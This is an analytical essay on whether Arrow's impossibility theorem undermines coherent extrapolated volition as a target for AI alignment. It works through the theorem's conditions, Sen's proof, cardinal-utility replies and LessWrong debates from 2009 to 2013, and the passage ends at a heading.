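# Arrow's impossibility theorem as an objection to coherent extrapolated volition

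## What do coherent extrapolated volition and Arrow's theorem say?

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposal about what a very powerful artificial intelligence should do, assuming its makers could reliably get it to do something complicated. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, published it in 2004 through the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Under CEV, the AI should carry out what humanity would want if people were better informed, wiser and more reflective, to the extent that those wishes agree.

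The economist Kenneth Arrow published his impossibility theorem in a 1951 book. The theorem belongs to social choice theory, the mathematical study of how a group can combine its members' preferences into one collective preference. Arrow proved that no procedure for doing this meets a short list of conditions, each of which looks mild. Between about 2008 and 2015, writers on LessWrong and similar forums, where Yudkowsky's ideas had many readers, asked whether Arrow's result means that humanity has no collective wish for an AI to carry out.

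### Fred and the two boxes

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, explains volition with an example. Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is to take box A, but his volition is to get box B. A helper could tell Fred where the diamond is, let him look inside, or quietly move the diamond into box A. Giving him box A without the diamond would not help him, since he asked for it only because he guessed wrong.

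With boxes, the step from Fred to a better-informed Fred is so short that it is easy to miss. Yudkowsky then asks a much harder question about what Fred would want the code of a benevolent superintelligence to look like. Fred is now a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI. He would need years of education before he could answer, and those years might change him so much that today's Fred would not recognise him. Yet today's Fred already has relevant wishes. He may not know what a paperclip is, but he would not want anyone to build a machine that covered the solar system with them. Extrapolation means working out what a person would want after learning more and reflecting longer. Yudkowsky calls the procedure that does this the "dynamic". The AI takes in facts about Fred's brain and the world and, by some complicated process that Yudkowsky leaves open, produces an account of Fred's volition.

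Four "if" clauses describe how the AI should extrapolate people's wishes. The diamond example illustrates *if we knew more*. *If we thought faster* covers someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks, but would see and prefer a simple method after another week of thought. Yudkowsky also includes thinking smarter in this clause.

*If we were more the people we wished we were* deals with desires that a person disowns. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it because Steve hurts people. His real reason is that he hates Steve, but he believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it. If Fred hated less, he would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky does not count the killing as part of Fred's volition. *If we had grown up farther together* rules out modelling the person each of us would become by making every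 decision alone in a padded cell. The extrapolation has to include how people change by dealing with one another.

This last clause changes what each person comes to want, by having them develop their wishes together with others, but it does not combine those wishes. Yudkowsky hopes that growing up together will bring people closer, and it may well do so, but the process still ends with billions of people who each have their own set of wishes. He allows that even one person's extrapolated wishes may be unpredictable, which he calls "spread", or self-contradictory, which he calls "muddle". An example of muddle is a man who would not want a banana if he had one but would complain if he didn't have one.

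### Why the wishes have to become one

Even if the AI extrapolates every living person's volition perfectly, their wishes may conflict, and there is only one future to steer. Yudkowsky rejects resolving the conflict by following one person's volition, such as the lead programmer's. He considers this unfair because the programmers are "ordinary shmucks" who deserve no larger vote than anyone else. He tests rival proposals by removing the adviser's own name from any advice. Dennis may think it fair that Dennis should own the world, but once his own recommendation of himself is struck out, he has no supporter, because nobody else has a reason to recommend him.

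Yudkowsky also wants to avoid giving people a motive to fight over the AI's starting point. He imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are cautious enough to fear their own mistakes, and who consider what they would tell an atheist American Jew building such a machine. He would never agree to implement the Qur'an. They might persuade him to distrust his present self, to extrapolate people's volitions, and to include the whole world, since he would not agree to include only Islam. Yudkowsky decides that he should take the advice he would give them. The thought experiment is a fairly good argument that rival builders could agree to count everybody, but it does not explain how to do the counting.

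Yudkowsky objects to avoiding the problem by starting with a separate wish for each individual, though he thinks humanity might sensibly end up there. Someone would first have to decide who counts as an individual (he mentions infants, people with brain damage and chimpanzees) and what happens when one person's wishes affect another's life. If each volition governs only its own domain, none can revise those rules later, so the programmers must get them right on the first try. The individual design is a "one-way hatch" because a collective decision can hand power to individuals, but separate individual powers cannot be turned back into a collective decision. He wants the agreement among a whole population's volitions to produce "a single final output decision".

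Yudkowsky called it "a real possibility" that, if 80 per cent of humanity proved selfish at the core, that majority would vote to disenfranchise the other 20 per cent. He declined to design the system to prevent this, because he thought fixing the outcome in advance would amount to the programmers taking over the world. At most, he thought, they could appoint someone with an off switch.

CEV would make only a first decision. Yudkowsky describes it as an "initial dynamic" for finding out what arrangement humanity would want next, which might be a constitution, a legislature or no AI at all. But even putting that question to billions of people requires some way of combining their answers. The 2004 text gives no formula for this. It offers rules of thumb for when wishes count as agreeing, but Yudkowsky gives them less weight a few pages later.

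His later restatement, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* on the technical explanation site Arbital, makes largely the same proposal with two clarifications. The AI should act on what people would want only "to whatever extent" most of them would want the same things, and nobody should attempt this with the first advanced AI they build. The page also gives a small example of the combining problem, which common sense can solve. Two people ask for juice, and their helper can carry only one kind. The helper should bring a kind that both like. Failing that, the helper should look for a kind that one likes and the other does not mind, and perhaps toss a coin over who gets their way.

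### A vote that goes in a circle

Trouble starts with three people and three options. The Marquis de Condorcet found the standard example in 1785, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) opens with it. The people rank options A, B and C like this:

| | First | Second | Third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person 1 | A | B | C |
| Person 2 | B | C | A |
| Person 3 | C | A | B |

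When the three vote on two options at a time, A beats B by two votes to one, because persons 1 and 3 prefer A to B. B beats C, because persons 1 and 2 prefer B to C. But C beats A, because persons 2 and 3 prefer C to A. A sensible person who preferred A to B and B to C would also prefer A to C. The group's preferences instead form a loop, called a Condorcet cycle. Whichever option the group picks, two of its three members prefer the same alternative.

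Holding the votes in sequence gives the group a winner, but which option wins depends on the order of the votes, even though everyone's preferences stay the same. If A meets B first and the winner meets C, then C wins. If B meets C first, A wins. If A meets C first, B wins.

Cycles are uncommon in so small a group. Three people who each rank three options without ties can do so in 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 ways, and only 12 of those produce a cycle. Arrow's theorem implies that no repair can satisfy all his conditions, including one that keeps majority voting for the other 204 and changes the result only for those 12.

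### Arrow's conditions

Condorcet and his successors mostly studied how particular voting methods behaved. Arrow instead wrote down properties that a good method should have and asked which methods have them.

Arrow's framework starts with a fixed set of options and a fixed, finite list of people. Options can be candidates, tax policies or, for CEV, entire futures. Each person ranks all the options, possibly with ties. The ranking is complete, meaning that for any two options the person either prefers one or is indifferent. It is also transitive, meaning that someone who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C. A profile is a list of everyone's rankings, and an aggregation rule turns each profile into one collective preference.

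There are 13 ways to rank three options if ties may occur, so three people can produce 13 × 13 × 13 = 2,197 profiles. An aggregation rule for them is in effect a table with 2,197 rows and a collective ranking in each row. That leaves 13 to the power of 2,197 conceivable rules, nearly all of them absurd. Arrow's question is whether a single acceptable rule is among them. He set these conditions, here in the form that later textbooks have settled on:

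- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives a result for every possible profile, that is, for every list of complete and transitive rankings, one per person.
- Social ordering: whatever the profile, the collective preference is itself complete and transitive.
- Pareto condition: whenever everyone strictly prefers one option to another, the collective preference ranks it strictly higher.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA): if every person ranks A against B in one profile exactly as they do in another, then the collective ranking of A against B is the same in both profiles.
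- Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose strict preferences the collective ranking follows in every profile and for every pair of options.

Arrow's theorem is that no aggregation rule satisfies all five conditions if there are at least three options and finitely many people.

Dropping any one condition makes the rest easy to satisfy. Pairwise majority voting fails only social ordering, because its results can form a cycle. A rule that ranks A over B over C no matter what anybody thinks fails only the Pareto condition, and a rule that copies person 1's ranking fails only non-dictatorship. Points systems that score each option by its place in everybody's list fail only IIA. Arrow called the conditions value judgments, not self-evident truths, and he accepted that some problems do not call for all of them.

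Arrow defended unrestricted domain by reasoning that a group chooses its rule before anybody knows what its members prefer, so a rule that presupposes nothing about their tastes must work for every possible combination of rankings. CEV's programmers would be in much the same position, since they would have to write the combining step before the AI had extrapolated anyone. Whether extrapolated wishes could really vary without limit is a further question. The condition covers only people whose preferences are consistent. It excludes Arbital's example of a diner who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions, because those preferences form a cycle. Applying the theorem to CEV therefore assumes, in CEV's favor, that extrapolation has already made every individual consistent.

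IIA is the condition that people most often misread. Scholars still dispute how to interpret it and what could justify it, but its formal requirement is clear enough. Compare the profile in the table above with one in which person 1 ranks the options B, A, C, person 2 ranks them C, A, B, and person 3 ranks them B, C, A. In both profiles, person 1 puts A above C and the other two put C above A. IIA therefore requires the collective ranking of A against C to be the same in both, even though B has changed position in everyone's list.

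"Dictator" is a technical term that does not imply power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a three-member committee that includes Zelig, who has no views of his own and always adopts those of whoever sits nearest. Zelig is always on the winning side of a majority vote, which makes him a dictator by Arrow's definition, though he is a follower. The example works only because Zelig's habit excludes most profiles. An unrestricted domain includes profiles in which the dictator disagrees with everybody else, and the collective ranking follows the dictator's preferences in those too.

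### How the proof finds a dictator

The economist Amartya Sen gave a clean proof of Arrow's theorem, which Starr and Moon (2010) set out in a few pages of *Social Choice Theory, Arrow Possibility Theorem*, lecture notes for economics students at the University of California, San Diego. The proof uses decisive groups. A group is decisive over A against B if the collective ranking puts A above B whenever all the group's members do, whatever everyone else thinks. The Pareto condition guarantees that everybody together forms a decisive group. The social choice theorist Cato notes that most proofs of the theorem then go through the same two lemmas: decisiveness spreads from one pair of options to all pairs, and any decisive group of two or more people contains a smaller decisive group.

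The proof of the spreading lemma starts with a group that wins on A against B in the hardest case, when all its members prefer A to B and all outsiders prefer B to A. Because the domain is unrestricted, the rule must cover a profile with two further options, C and D, in which the members rank the options C, A, B, D, while every outsider ranks C above A, B above A, and B above D. The outsiders may rank C against D either way. Everybody prefers C to A and B to D, so by the Pareto condition the collective ranking puts C above A and B above D. It also puts A above B, because the group wins on A against B by assumption. By transitivity, it puts C above D.

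The argument did not use the outsiders' preferences between C and D, and by IIA the positions of A and B cannot affect the collective ranking of C and D. So in any profile where the group's members prefer C to D, the collective ranking places C above D. The group is therefore decisive over C against D, which was not assumed at the start.

When the new pair shares an option with the old one, a similar argument works with fewer options. To get from "A against B" to the reverse pair, "B against A", the proof must go through a third option, which is one place where the theorem needs at least three options. With only two options, there can be no cycle, and majority voting satisfies every condition.

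For the shrinking lemma, take a decisive group with at least two members and split it into two parts, left and right. Consider this profile, which the rule must again cover because of unrestricted domain:

| | First | Second | Third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left part | A | B | C |
| Right part | B | C | A |
| Everyone else | C | A | B |

These preferences form Condorcet's cycle, with groups in place of voters. Both parts of the decisive group prefer B to C, so the collective ranking puts B above C. That ranking is complete, so it either puts A above C or does not.

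If the social ranking puts A above C, the left part has prevailed over everyone else, because only its members prefer A to C. By IIA, it prevails on A versus C whenever opinion on that pair divides the same way, so by the spreading lemma it is decisive over every pair. If the social ranking does not put A above C, then C is at least level with A. Since B ranks above C, transitivity puts B above A. Only the right part prefers B to A, so by the same reasoning it is decisive over every pair.

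The theorem follows by starting with the group of all people, which is decisive, and repeatedly splitting it, each time keeping whichever part is decisive. Because the number of people is finite, this process ends with one person who is decisive over every pair, and that person is a dictator. The proof uses non-dictatorship only here, where it contradicts the result. Starr and Moon list it among the premises of the spreading lemma, but their argument for the lemma never uses it.

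Piggins (2017) points out in *Sen’s proofs of the Arrow and Gibbard theorems* that the spreading lemma needs transitivity only for strict preference, while the shrinking lemma also needs it for ties, in the step from "C is at least level with A" to "B ranks above A". The philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that letting collective ties be intransitive still leaves a group of oligarchs whose unanimous preferences always prevail, and each of whom can block any result he opposes.

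### Rankings, utilities and thermometers

Arrow's proof uses only ordinal preferences, which give the order of the options and nothing more. In an example from the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk could write this down as 3, 2 and 1, or just as well as 100, 0 and −8. The textbook also explains what it takes for the numbers to mean more. Cardinal utilities are numbers that also show how large one of a person's preference gaps is relative to another. They are like temperatures, where the zero point and the unit are conventions but the relative size of the gaps is the same on every scale. Ten degrees Celsius is 50 degrees Fahrenheit, and 20 is 68, so the second temperature is "twice as hot" only in Celsius. But the step from 20 to 40 degrees Celsius is twice the step from 10 to 20 on both scales, since the same steps in Fahrenheit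 are 36 and 18 degrees.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s how to obtain numbers of this kind from choices among lotteries. Their method gives a bad outcome utility 0 and a good outcome utility 1. The utility of a third outcome between them is the chance of the good outcome in a lottery over the two that the person finds exactly as attractive as the third. If that chance is one in five, the third outcome has utility 1/5. The method works for anyone whose preferences are complete and transitive and meet three further axioms about lotteries. One of these is sometimes also called "independence of irrelevant alternatives", but it concerns mixing lotteries and is not Arrow's condition. The result is VNM utility, which is fixed except for the choice of zero point and unit. If U represents a person's preferences, so does aU + b for any positive a and any b, and no other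 function does.

VNM utility does not always measure strength of preference. Someone who dislikes gambling will have different VNM utilities from someone who does not, even if they enjoy the outcomes equally. *‘Cardinal Utility’ and Risky Choice* explains that a scale derived from lotteries matches a scale of differences in preference only under certain conditions.

So far, nothing links one person's utility numbers to another's. Suppose Ann gives option A utility 1 and option B utility 0, while Bob gives A 0 and B 1. If we add the utilities, the options tie. If we then measure Bob's utilities in a unit one-tenth the size, he gives B 10, and B wins 10 to 1 although nothing about Bob has changed. Interpersonal comparability is the assumption that there is a fact about how large one person's utility gains are relative to another's, so Bob's unit can't be chosen arbitrarily. Arrow thought there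 was no such fact and that adding different people's utilities made no sense, which is why his rules use only rankings. But in Yudkowsky's 2004 text, a strong wish of a few people can offset a faint wish of many, so the AI would need a way to compare utilities between people, or some substitute for it.

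## Who argued that the theorem defeats the proposal, and how?

Yudkowsky never mentions Arrow in his 2004 text, though he often discusses voting. In the ten questions and answers at the end, readers pressed him on majorities and minorities. One worried that a majority of extrapolated people could abolish rights that no majority should touch. Yudkowsky answered that the AI has nowhere to look up such rights and can only ask people. Replying to another, he considered giving more weight to the wise and kind, and pointed out that a majority of extrapolated volitions would first have to decide how to judge wisdom and kindness. He also imagined the AI reporting, with 99 per cent confidence, that between 78 and 82 per cent of humanity would agree on some proposition.

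A vote on a proposition has only two options, yes or no, so majority voting satisfies all of Arrow's conditions. But the question of how to judge wisdom has many possible answers, as does CEV's main question of what arrangement humanity would want next. Splitting such a question into a series of two-way votes brings back Condorcet's problem, because the order of the votes can decide the winner. The text was therefore open to the objection from the start, but it seems that nobody raised it for seven years.

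### Before 2011

People in neighbouring circles already knew the theorem and used it against talk of a collective will. In April 2000, on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for technological optimists, T0Morrow's *Re: Re: Bill Joy interviewed in Salon* (2000) accused the computer scientist Bill Joy of ignoring Arrow and of "muddled thinking" about how some collective "we" chooses the shape of the world. When another member asked for a reference, T0Morrow explained the theorem through Condorcet's paradox. He also granted that it would go too far to say Arrow had proved a social ranking logically impossible, since somebody could always claim that a revolutionary vanguard knows what society wants. The economist Robin Hanson quoted that concession in his reply, *Arrow's Social Choice Theorem* (2000).

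Early critics of CEV raised other objections. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, wrote about the proposal on SL4, the mailing list where Yudkowsky discussed it. In *Iterated Collective Volition Extrapolation* (2005), he called all ideas in this direction "highly science-fictional" and doubted that they would ever matter in practice. In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005), Bill Hibbard first complained that Yudkowsky discounted the politics of the years before the proposed AI exists. Web searches turn up no use of Arrow's theorem against CEV on SL4 or on Overcoming Bias, the blog where Yudkowsky wrote before LessWrong opened, but a search could easily miss a single message in a large archive.

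LessWrong users argued about the theorem in 2009, but their argument concerned a group voting on a course of action. The user who started it claimed that the group could avoid Arrow's result by scoring the options instead of ranking them.

### The posts of 2011 and 2013

The earliest post to set the theorem against CEV is Luke Muehlhauser's *Cognitive Neuroscience, Arrow's Impossibility Theorem, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, published on 25 September 2011 under the username lukeprog. Muehlhauser raises the objection in order to dismiss it. He asks readers to suppose that an AI has already worked out everybody's preferences and is extrapolating them. In this scenario, people's beliefs converge, because ideal reasoners who start from the same assumptions and know one another's opinions cannot go on disagreeing about facts. Their values, such as Muehlhauser's own, the reader's and those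 of the American politician Sarah Palin, converge less well.

Muehlhauser then lists four properties he would like the AI's final utility function to have: non-dictatorship, determinism (the same choices and the same utility function lead to the same decision), the Pareto condition and IIA. The 2009 contributor had listed the same four in the same order. Muehlhauser says that Arrow's theorem rules out having all four if preferences are ordinal, but he avoids this result by arguing from neuroscience that the brain stores preferences cardinally.

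Muehlhauser's list of conditions does not quite match Arrow's. It omits unrestricted domain, which both lemmas of the proof rely on. His version of IIA concerns what happens when a new option C is added, while Arrow's compares two profiles over the same options. The list also omits transitivity, but his use of a utility function implies it, because ranking options by numerical value is always transitive.

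Eighteen months later, *A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV* defended the objection. An account that LessWrong now shows only as anonymous posted it on 27 March 2013, adapting the title of Arrow's 1950 article, *A difficulty in the concept of social welfare*. The author argued that Muehlhauser's way around the theorem fails because Ehud Kalai and David Schmeidler extended Arrow's result to cardinal utilities in 1977, so the theorem also applies to any AI that describes people by VNM utilities. The extension uses a continuity axiom, which is a condition on the combining rule, though the author took it for an assumption about people's preferences. The post concludes that Arrow's theorem "may serve as one of the strongest objections against CEV".

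The author also considered what CEV's designers might give up. Dropping transitivity seemed dangerous, because an agent with circular preferences will accept a series of deals that is sure to leave it worse off. Suppose an AI prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and the world is in state C. It would spend resources to reach B, more to reach A, and more again to return to C. An AI that foresaw the whole cycle might decline the first step, so the danger is less certain than the author suggests. Weakening IIA seemed more feasible to the author, who had the impression from a quick look at the literature that welfare economists often do this. This fits poorly with the author's view that the objection is among the strongest, because if designers can reasonably relax IIA, the theorem forces CEV to give something up but doesn't refute it.

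Yudkowsky asked in the comments what goes wrong if the AI adds everyone's utility functions, and why he should care. The author answered that the sum is transitive but breaks at least one of Arrow's conditions, and that this matters because human values are fragile and an imperfect procedure would "shatter" them. Another commenter, Qiaochu_Yuan, pointed out that the sum Yudkowsky had in mind lies outside the framework of the 1977 paper. Kalai and Schmeidler allow the rule to use utilities only up to a choice of zero point and unit, while Yudkowsky was supposing that each person has one definite utility function. The author, the only person who had argued at length that the theorem threatens CEV, apologised for the mistake in the same thread and gave up part of the case.

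### The argument in four premises

Neither post sets out the whole argument. Assembled from both, it goes like this:

1. The AI needs a single ranking of possible futures, and the ranking must be complete and transitive.
2. A fixed rule, with no element of chance, should produce this ranking from people's preferences, whatever those turn out to be, and the rule should satisfy the Pareto condition, IIA and non-dictatorship.
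3. People will still disagree after extrapolation.
4. People's preferences are ordinal, or at any rate the rule can use only their order.

The conclusion is that no acceptable rule exists, so humanity has no collective volition for an AI to carry out. At first sight, the theorem appears to imply the same about any people, and the earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on the theorem raises the possibility that a people has no common will.

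Given at least three futures and a finite number of people, premises 1, 2 and 4 already contradict one another. Premise 3 makes the contradiction matter. If extrapolated people always arrived at identical rankings, the AI could copy the shared one. Everyone would then be a dictator in Arrow's sense, but no one would have reason to mind. Premise 3 is also weaker than the phrase "whatever those turn out to be" in premise 2, which covers every possible set of rankings. People can disagree strongly without disagreeing in the particular ways Arrow's proof requires. Muehlhauser assumed premise 3 for the sake of the example. Mitchell_Porter, commenting on his post, argued for it on the grounds that someone who reflects long enough may shed the egalitarian values a culture has taught and end up caring mainly about himself. He called this "very plausible" but offered no evidence for it.

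Yudkowsky himself had given premise 1 some support. In a June 2004 message to SL4, he wrote that expected utility began as a way of summarising any set of decisions that obeys certain consistency axioms, and he described the collective volition as the function that makes decisions about the AI's own code. To be consistent in this sense, that function has to be transitive. But CEV is supposed to make only one first decision, which requires a winning option rather than a complete ranking of every possible future.

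Premise 2 assumes the most. The 2013 author needed breaking even one of Arrow's conditions to be bad enough that CEV fails, not just worse than meeting them all. The author's support for this was the claim that values are fragile, meaning that if one ingredient of a good life is left out, the rest may be worth little. But that claim is about what people want, while IIA is a condition on the rule that combines their preferences, and the author gave no reason why a rule that violates IIA would lose any ingredient. The commenter jacobt made a similar objection, saying that worldwide range voting, in which everyone scores every option, would be a poor way to decide everything but would most likely not cause an existential catastrophe.

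### What the replies deny

Most of the replies were comments of a few sentences each under one of the two posts. The report includes Yudkowsky's answers from 2004 because they bear on the argument, though he was not responding to Arrow's theorem.

| Who | Reply | Premise denied |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yudkowsky, 2004 | If people's wishes do not cohere, "humanity wants nothing in particular" is a permitted answer, and the AI should not force another | 1 |
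| Yudkowsky, 2004 | Better information, more thought and better character remove many conflicts | 3 |
| Muehlhauser, 2011 | The brain records how strong a preference is | 4 |
| Wei Dai, 2011 | Economists already work with VNM utilities, and the trouble lies in combining them | 4 |
| Qiaochu_Yuan, 2013 | A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi is more relevant than Arrow's, and adding people's actual utility functions is possible | 4 |
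| Yudkowsky, 2013 | IIA is not morally compelling, since a losing option can properly affect what others have to pay to prevent it | 2 |
| Nisan, 2013 | Anyone troubled by the 1977 theorem can give up determinism, continuity or IIA | 2 |
| jacobt, 2013 | Fix a weight for each person in advance and add the utilities | 4 |
| jacobt, 2013 | Use a procedure that involves chance | 2 |

A lottery makes the last reply precise. It draws one person at random and adopts that person's ranking. The result is always complete and transitive, it respects unanimity, and the chance that A ends up above B depends only on how many people rank A above B. No one is a dictator beforehand, because everyone has the same chance of being drawn. Arrow's theorem does not apply, because the same set of individual rankings can produce different collective rankings. As a design for CEV, though, the lottery would let one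 random person's wishes determine the entire future and leave billions of others with no say. Yudkowsky had rejected following a single volition as unfair, and the lottery answers only part of his complaint, by giving the programmers no better odds than anyone else.

Nearly all the criticism in the 2011 and 2013 threads targeted premises 2 and 4. Hardly anyone in those threads argued that extrapolated people would agree, although Yudkowsky had relied most on this hope in 2004.

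### How many people believed it

Few people seem to have argued that the theorem defeats the proposal. Wei Dai, a regular contributor to LessWrong, called Muehlhauser's post "confused, or just confusing" in a 2011 comment. He doubted that many people saw ordinal utilities and Arrow's theorem as the main obstacle to combining preferences. He thought the real difficulty was that infinitely many utility functions fit each person's VNM preferences equally well, and that there is no obviously natural way to combine two such families of functions. A person's brain might happen to use one function from its family, but he found it morally indefensible to let that accident determine how much the person counts. Muehlhauser replied that he did not know how to solve this problem, which was beyond the scope of the post, and promised to correct the passage that portrayed most economists as ordinalists.

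Votes on LessWrong suggest the same. Wei Dai's comment has 18 points, and the post it criticises has 26. The 2013 post, the only one to press the objection, has 6, while Qiaochu_Yuan's comment that Harsanyi matters more than Arrow has 31. These scores reflect only the opinions of those who voted, and LessWrong readers were friendlier to Yudkowsky's ideas than most people.

Diego Caleiro's work gives a better idea of what worried CEV's critics. Caleiro, a philosopher who had been a visiting fellow at the Singularity Institute, outlined CEV's problems in *Topics to discuss CEV* and asked readers for any he had missed. Under "troubles with coherence" he asked whether one person in two different moods might have two different volitions. Readers suggested leaving out the extrapolation, and asked what would happen if an improved humanity wished to stop existing and how the AI would behave while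 it was still computing the answer. Neither Caleiro nor anyone who replied mentioned Arrow. He later wrote a three-part series, including *Troubles With CEV Part1* and its sequel, in which he drew many of the objections from "scattered discussions found on the web".

In February 2015, Katja Grace's LessWrong reading group on *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about the dangers of advanced AI, reached the subject of CEV. The page for that session linked to Muehlhauser's post about the theorem, but this doesn't show that Grace accepted the objection, especially as the post rejects it. LessWrong lists only two other posts that link to Muehlhauser's, one of which is the anonymous post of 2013.

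### Impossibility theorems in academic work on AI

Academic work on AI has discussed impossibility theorems but not this argument. Peter Eckersley's *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, which grew out of a 2017 conference poster, never mentions CEV and spends only a few sentences on Arrow. Eckersley says that Arrow's result depends on two constraints that may not apply to AI systems: preferences cannot be compared between people, and the procedure must give people an incentive to be honest. Rejecting the first constraint amounts to denying premise 4. The second is a mistake, because Arrow's conditions include nothing about honesty or incentives.

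Eckersley was more troubled by theorems about the value of whole populations. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved in 2000 that any complete ranking of possible populations must have at least one of six features that nearly everyone finds objectionable. One is the Repugnant Conclusion, that for any population of very happy people there is a better, much larger population whose members have lives barely worth living. The proof arranges several possible worlds in a circle so that the principles ruling out these features together imply that each world is better than the next. A single person can hold all of these principles, so comparing different people's preferences does not remove the conflict. In CEV, it would arise before Arrow's problem, while the AI was still trying to make one person's wishes consistent.

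Eckersley proposes giving up the complete ranking. An AI could call some pairs of worlds incomparable, but to break a circle it must leave at least two comparisons open, because if only one were open, the others would settle it by transitivity. Alternatively, the AI could assign a probability to each possible ranking. Eckersley proves that in a circle of n + 1 steps, the AI must then violate at least one step with a probability of 1/(n + 1) or more.

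Every ranking breaks at least one step of the circle, so the probabilities of breaking each step add up to at least 1, and the largest must be at least 1 divided by the number of steps. Eckersley does not apply the result to voting, but the same arithmetic fits Condorcet's three voters, whose majorities want A above B, B above C and C above A. If the AI picks the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB with equal probability, it goes against each majority one time in three, and no other set of probabilities brings all three chances below one third.

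From this Eckersley concludes that AI systems making high-stakes decisions should not have a totally ordered objective, which denies premise 1. He also worries, in a footnote, that methods that learn values by pooling existing people's preferences may already favour those people over others who might exist later. CEV would pool preferences in the same way, starting from the volitions of everyone now alive.

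## Does measuring how strongly people prefer things avoid the theorem?

Arrow's rules start from rankings, which don't distinguish weak preferences from strong ones. The most common reply to the objection is that if an AI knew how strongly people prefer one future to another, it could combine their wishes without running into the theorem. Writers on LessWrong made this reply twice, first about scores that people write on slips of paper and then about the firing rates of nerve cells.

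### Scores from 0 to 10

The user who started the 2009 discussion described a group of rationalists who agree on all the facts but want different things. In Arrow's setup, each of them would rank the possible actions. The user instead had them score each action with any number from 0 to 10. The group then adds the scores and prefers whichever action has the higher total.

The user checked this procedure against the same four conditions that Muehlhauser would list two years later. Nobody is a dictator. If ten people all give A 0 and B 10, B leads by 100 to 0, and one person changing their scores can at most make it 90 to 10. The procedure involves no chance. If everybody scores A above B, A's total is higher. Adding an option C doesn't change the totals for A and B, as long as everybody's scores for them stay the same.

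Arrow's theorem covers procedures that start from rankings, and adding scores is a different kind of procedure. The user did not claim that Arrow's proof contains an error. The user said that applying the theorem to scores is like a past confusion in physics. Earnshaw's theorem shows that no arrangement of stationary magnets is stable, and people took this to mean that magnetic levitation was impossible, although a spinning magnet can float.

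The economist John Harsanyi made this point in the 1950s, soon after Arrow's work appeared, and others rediscovered it around 2000, according to *Arrow's "impossibility" theorem*, a web page by supporters of range voting (the usual name for adding or averaging scores). Arrow eventually accepted it. In a 2012 interview, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on his theorem, he described voters who call each option very good, good or bad instead of ranking them. He said his theorem did not include this possibility and that it "changes the nature of voting".

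### The same rankings, different results

A commenter on the 2009 post objected that the procedure fails the condition the user had called determinism, because the same rankings can lead to different outcomes. If Ann gives A 6 points and B 5, while Bob gives A 2 and B 8, B wins by 13 to 8. If Ann instead gives A 10 and B 1, while Bob gives A 5 and B 6, A wins by 15 to 7, even though Ann still prefers A and Bob still prefers B.

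"Yes, that's the point", the user answered. The user took determinism to mean only that the procedure involves no randomness. The user thought people should be able to express that some differences matter much more than others, and gave the example of a vote between receiving a thousand dollars, receiving nothing, and having one's country destroyed in a nuclear war. A ranking puts these three in order but doesn't show that the second gap is vastly larger than the first.

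The commenter replied that determinism has a technical meaning in Arrow's theorem, where the collective ranking may change only if somebody's ranking does. The user then said that a vote between the Democrats, the Greens and the Republicans is very different from a vote between the Democrats, the Greens and a hostile superintelligence, even if everyone's order of preference is the same in both. The commenter kept to the technical definition but was starting to think that determinism in this sense is less desirable than people usually suppose.

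Determinism is part of Arrow's definition of an aggregation rule, not one of his listed conditions. The definition requires exactly one result for each profile of rankings. Adding scores can produce different results for the same profile, because different scores can give the same rankings, so it does not meet the definition.

Whether adding scores also violates independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) depends on how the condition is worded. One version requires the collective ranking of A against B to depend only on people's scores for A and B, which a sum of scores satisfies. Another requires it to depend only on how each person ranks A against B, which a sum of scores fails, as the example of Ann and Bob shows. The two versions are equivalent if people submit only rankings. In a section of *Arrow's "impossibility" theorem* headed "The fine print", the range voting supporters grant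 that their method breaks the condition under some of its published wordings.

The 2009 proposal avoids the theorem by using information that Arrow excluded. This seems legitimate to me, and the nuclear war example is a good argument for using that information. But the proposal leaves open where the scores come from.

### Who fills in the scores?

Much of the 2009 thread was about tactical voting. Several commenters pointed out that in a large electorate, a voter does best to give some options 10 and the rest 0, since anything in between wastes part of the vote. If everyone does this, the result is approval voting, in which people mark the options they can accept, and most of the information about strength of preference is lost.

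A voter who is unsure how others will vote can sometimes do better by giving a middle score. In one commenter's example, a voter gains $1,000 if A wins, nothing if B wins, and loses $1,000 if C wins. The other voters' totals for A, B and C are equally likely to be 92, 93 and 90 or 88, 92 and 99. If the voter scores them 10, 0, 0, A wins in the first case and C in the second, for an average of $0. Scoring them 10, 10, 0 makes B win both times, which also gives $0. Scoring them 10, 8, 0 makes A win in the first case and B in the second, for an average gain of $500.

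Such tactics matter less for CEV, because the AI would work out what people want instead of collecting ballots. But the AI must then convert each person's wishes into scores. The obvious method is to score each person's best future 10 and worst future 0, and to place the others in between by their VNM utility.

With this method, the scores for A and B depend on what else is on the list. Suppose A and B are the only options, and Ann prefers A while Bob prefers B. Ann scores A 10 and B 0, Bob does the reverse, and the options tie at 10. Now add C, which Ann hates and Bob places halfway between the other two. Ann's scores become A 10, B 9, C 0, because the difference between A and B looks small to her next to C. Bob's are B 10, C 5, A 0. B now beats A 19 to 10, although neither of them has changed their mind about A or B.

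Commenters in 2009 raised the same difficulty about human voters. The user answered that IIA constrains the procedure, not the voters, so the procedure still satisfies IIA if people change their scores when C appears. This is a fair answer for an election, but in CEV nobody writes down any scores, so the conversion is part of the procedure, which then violates IIA. An AI that considered every possible future from the start would never have to add an option, but its ranking of A and B would still depend on how Ann feels about C.

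### Preferences in the brain

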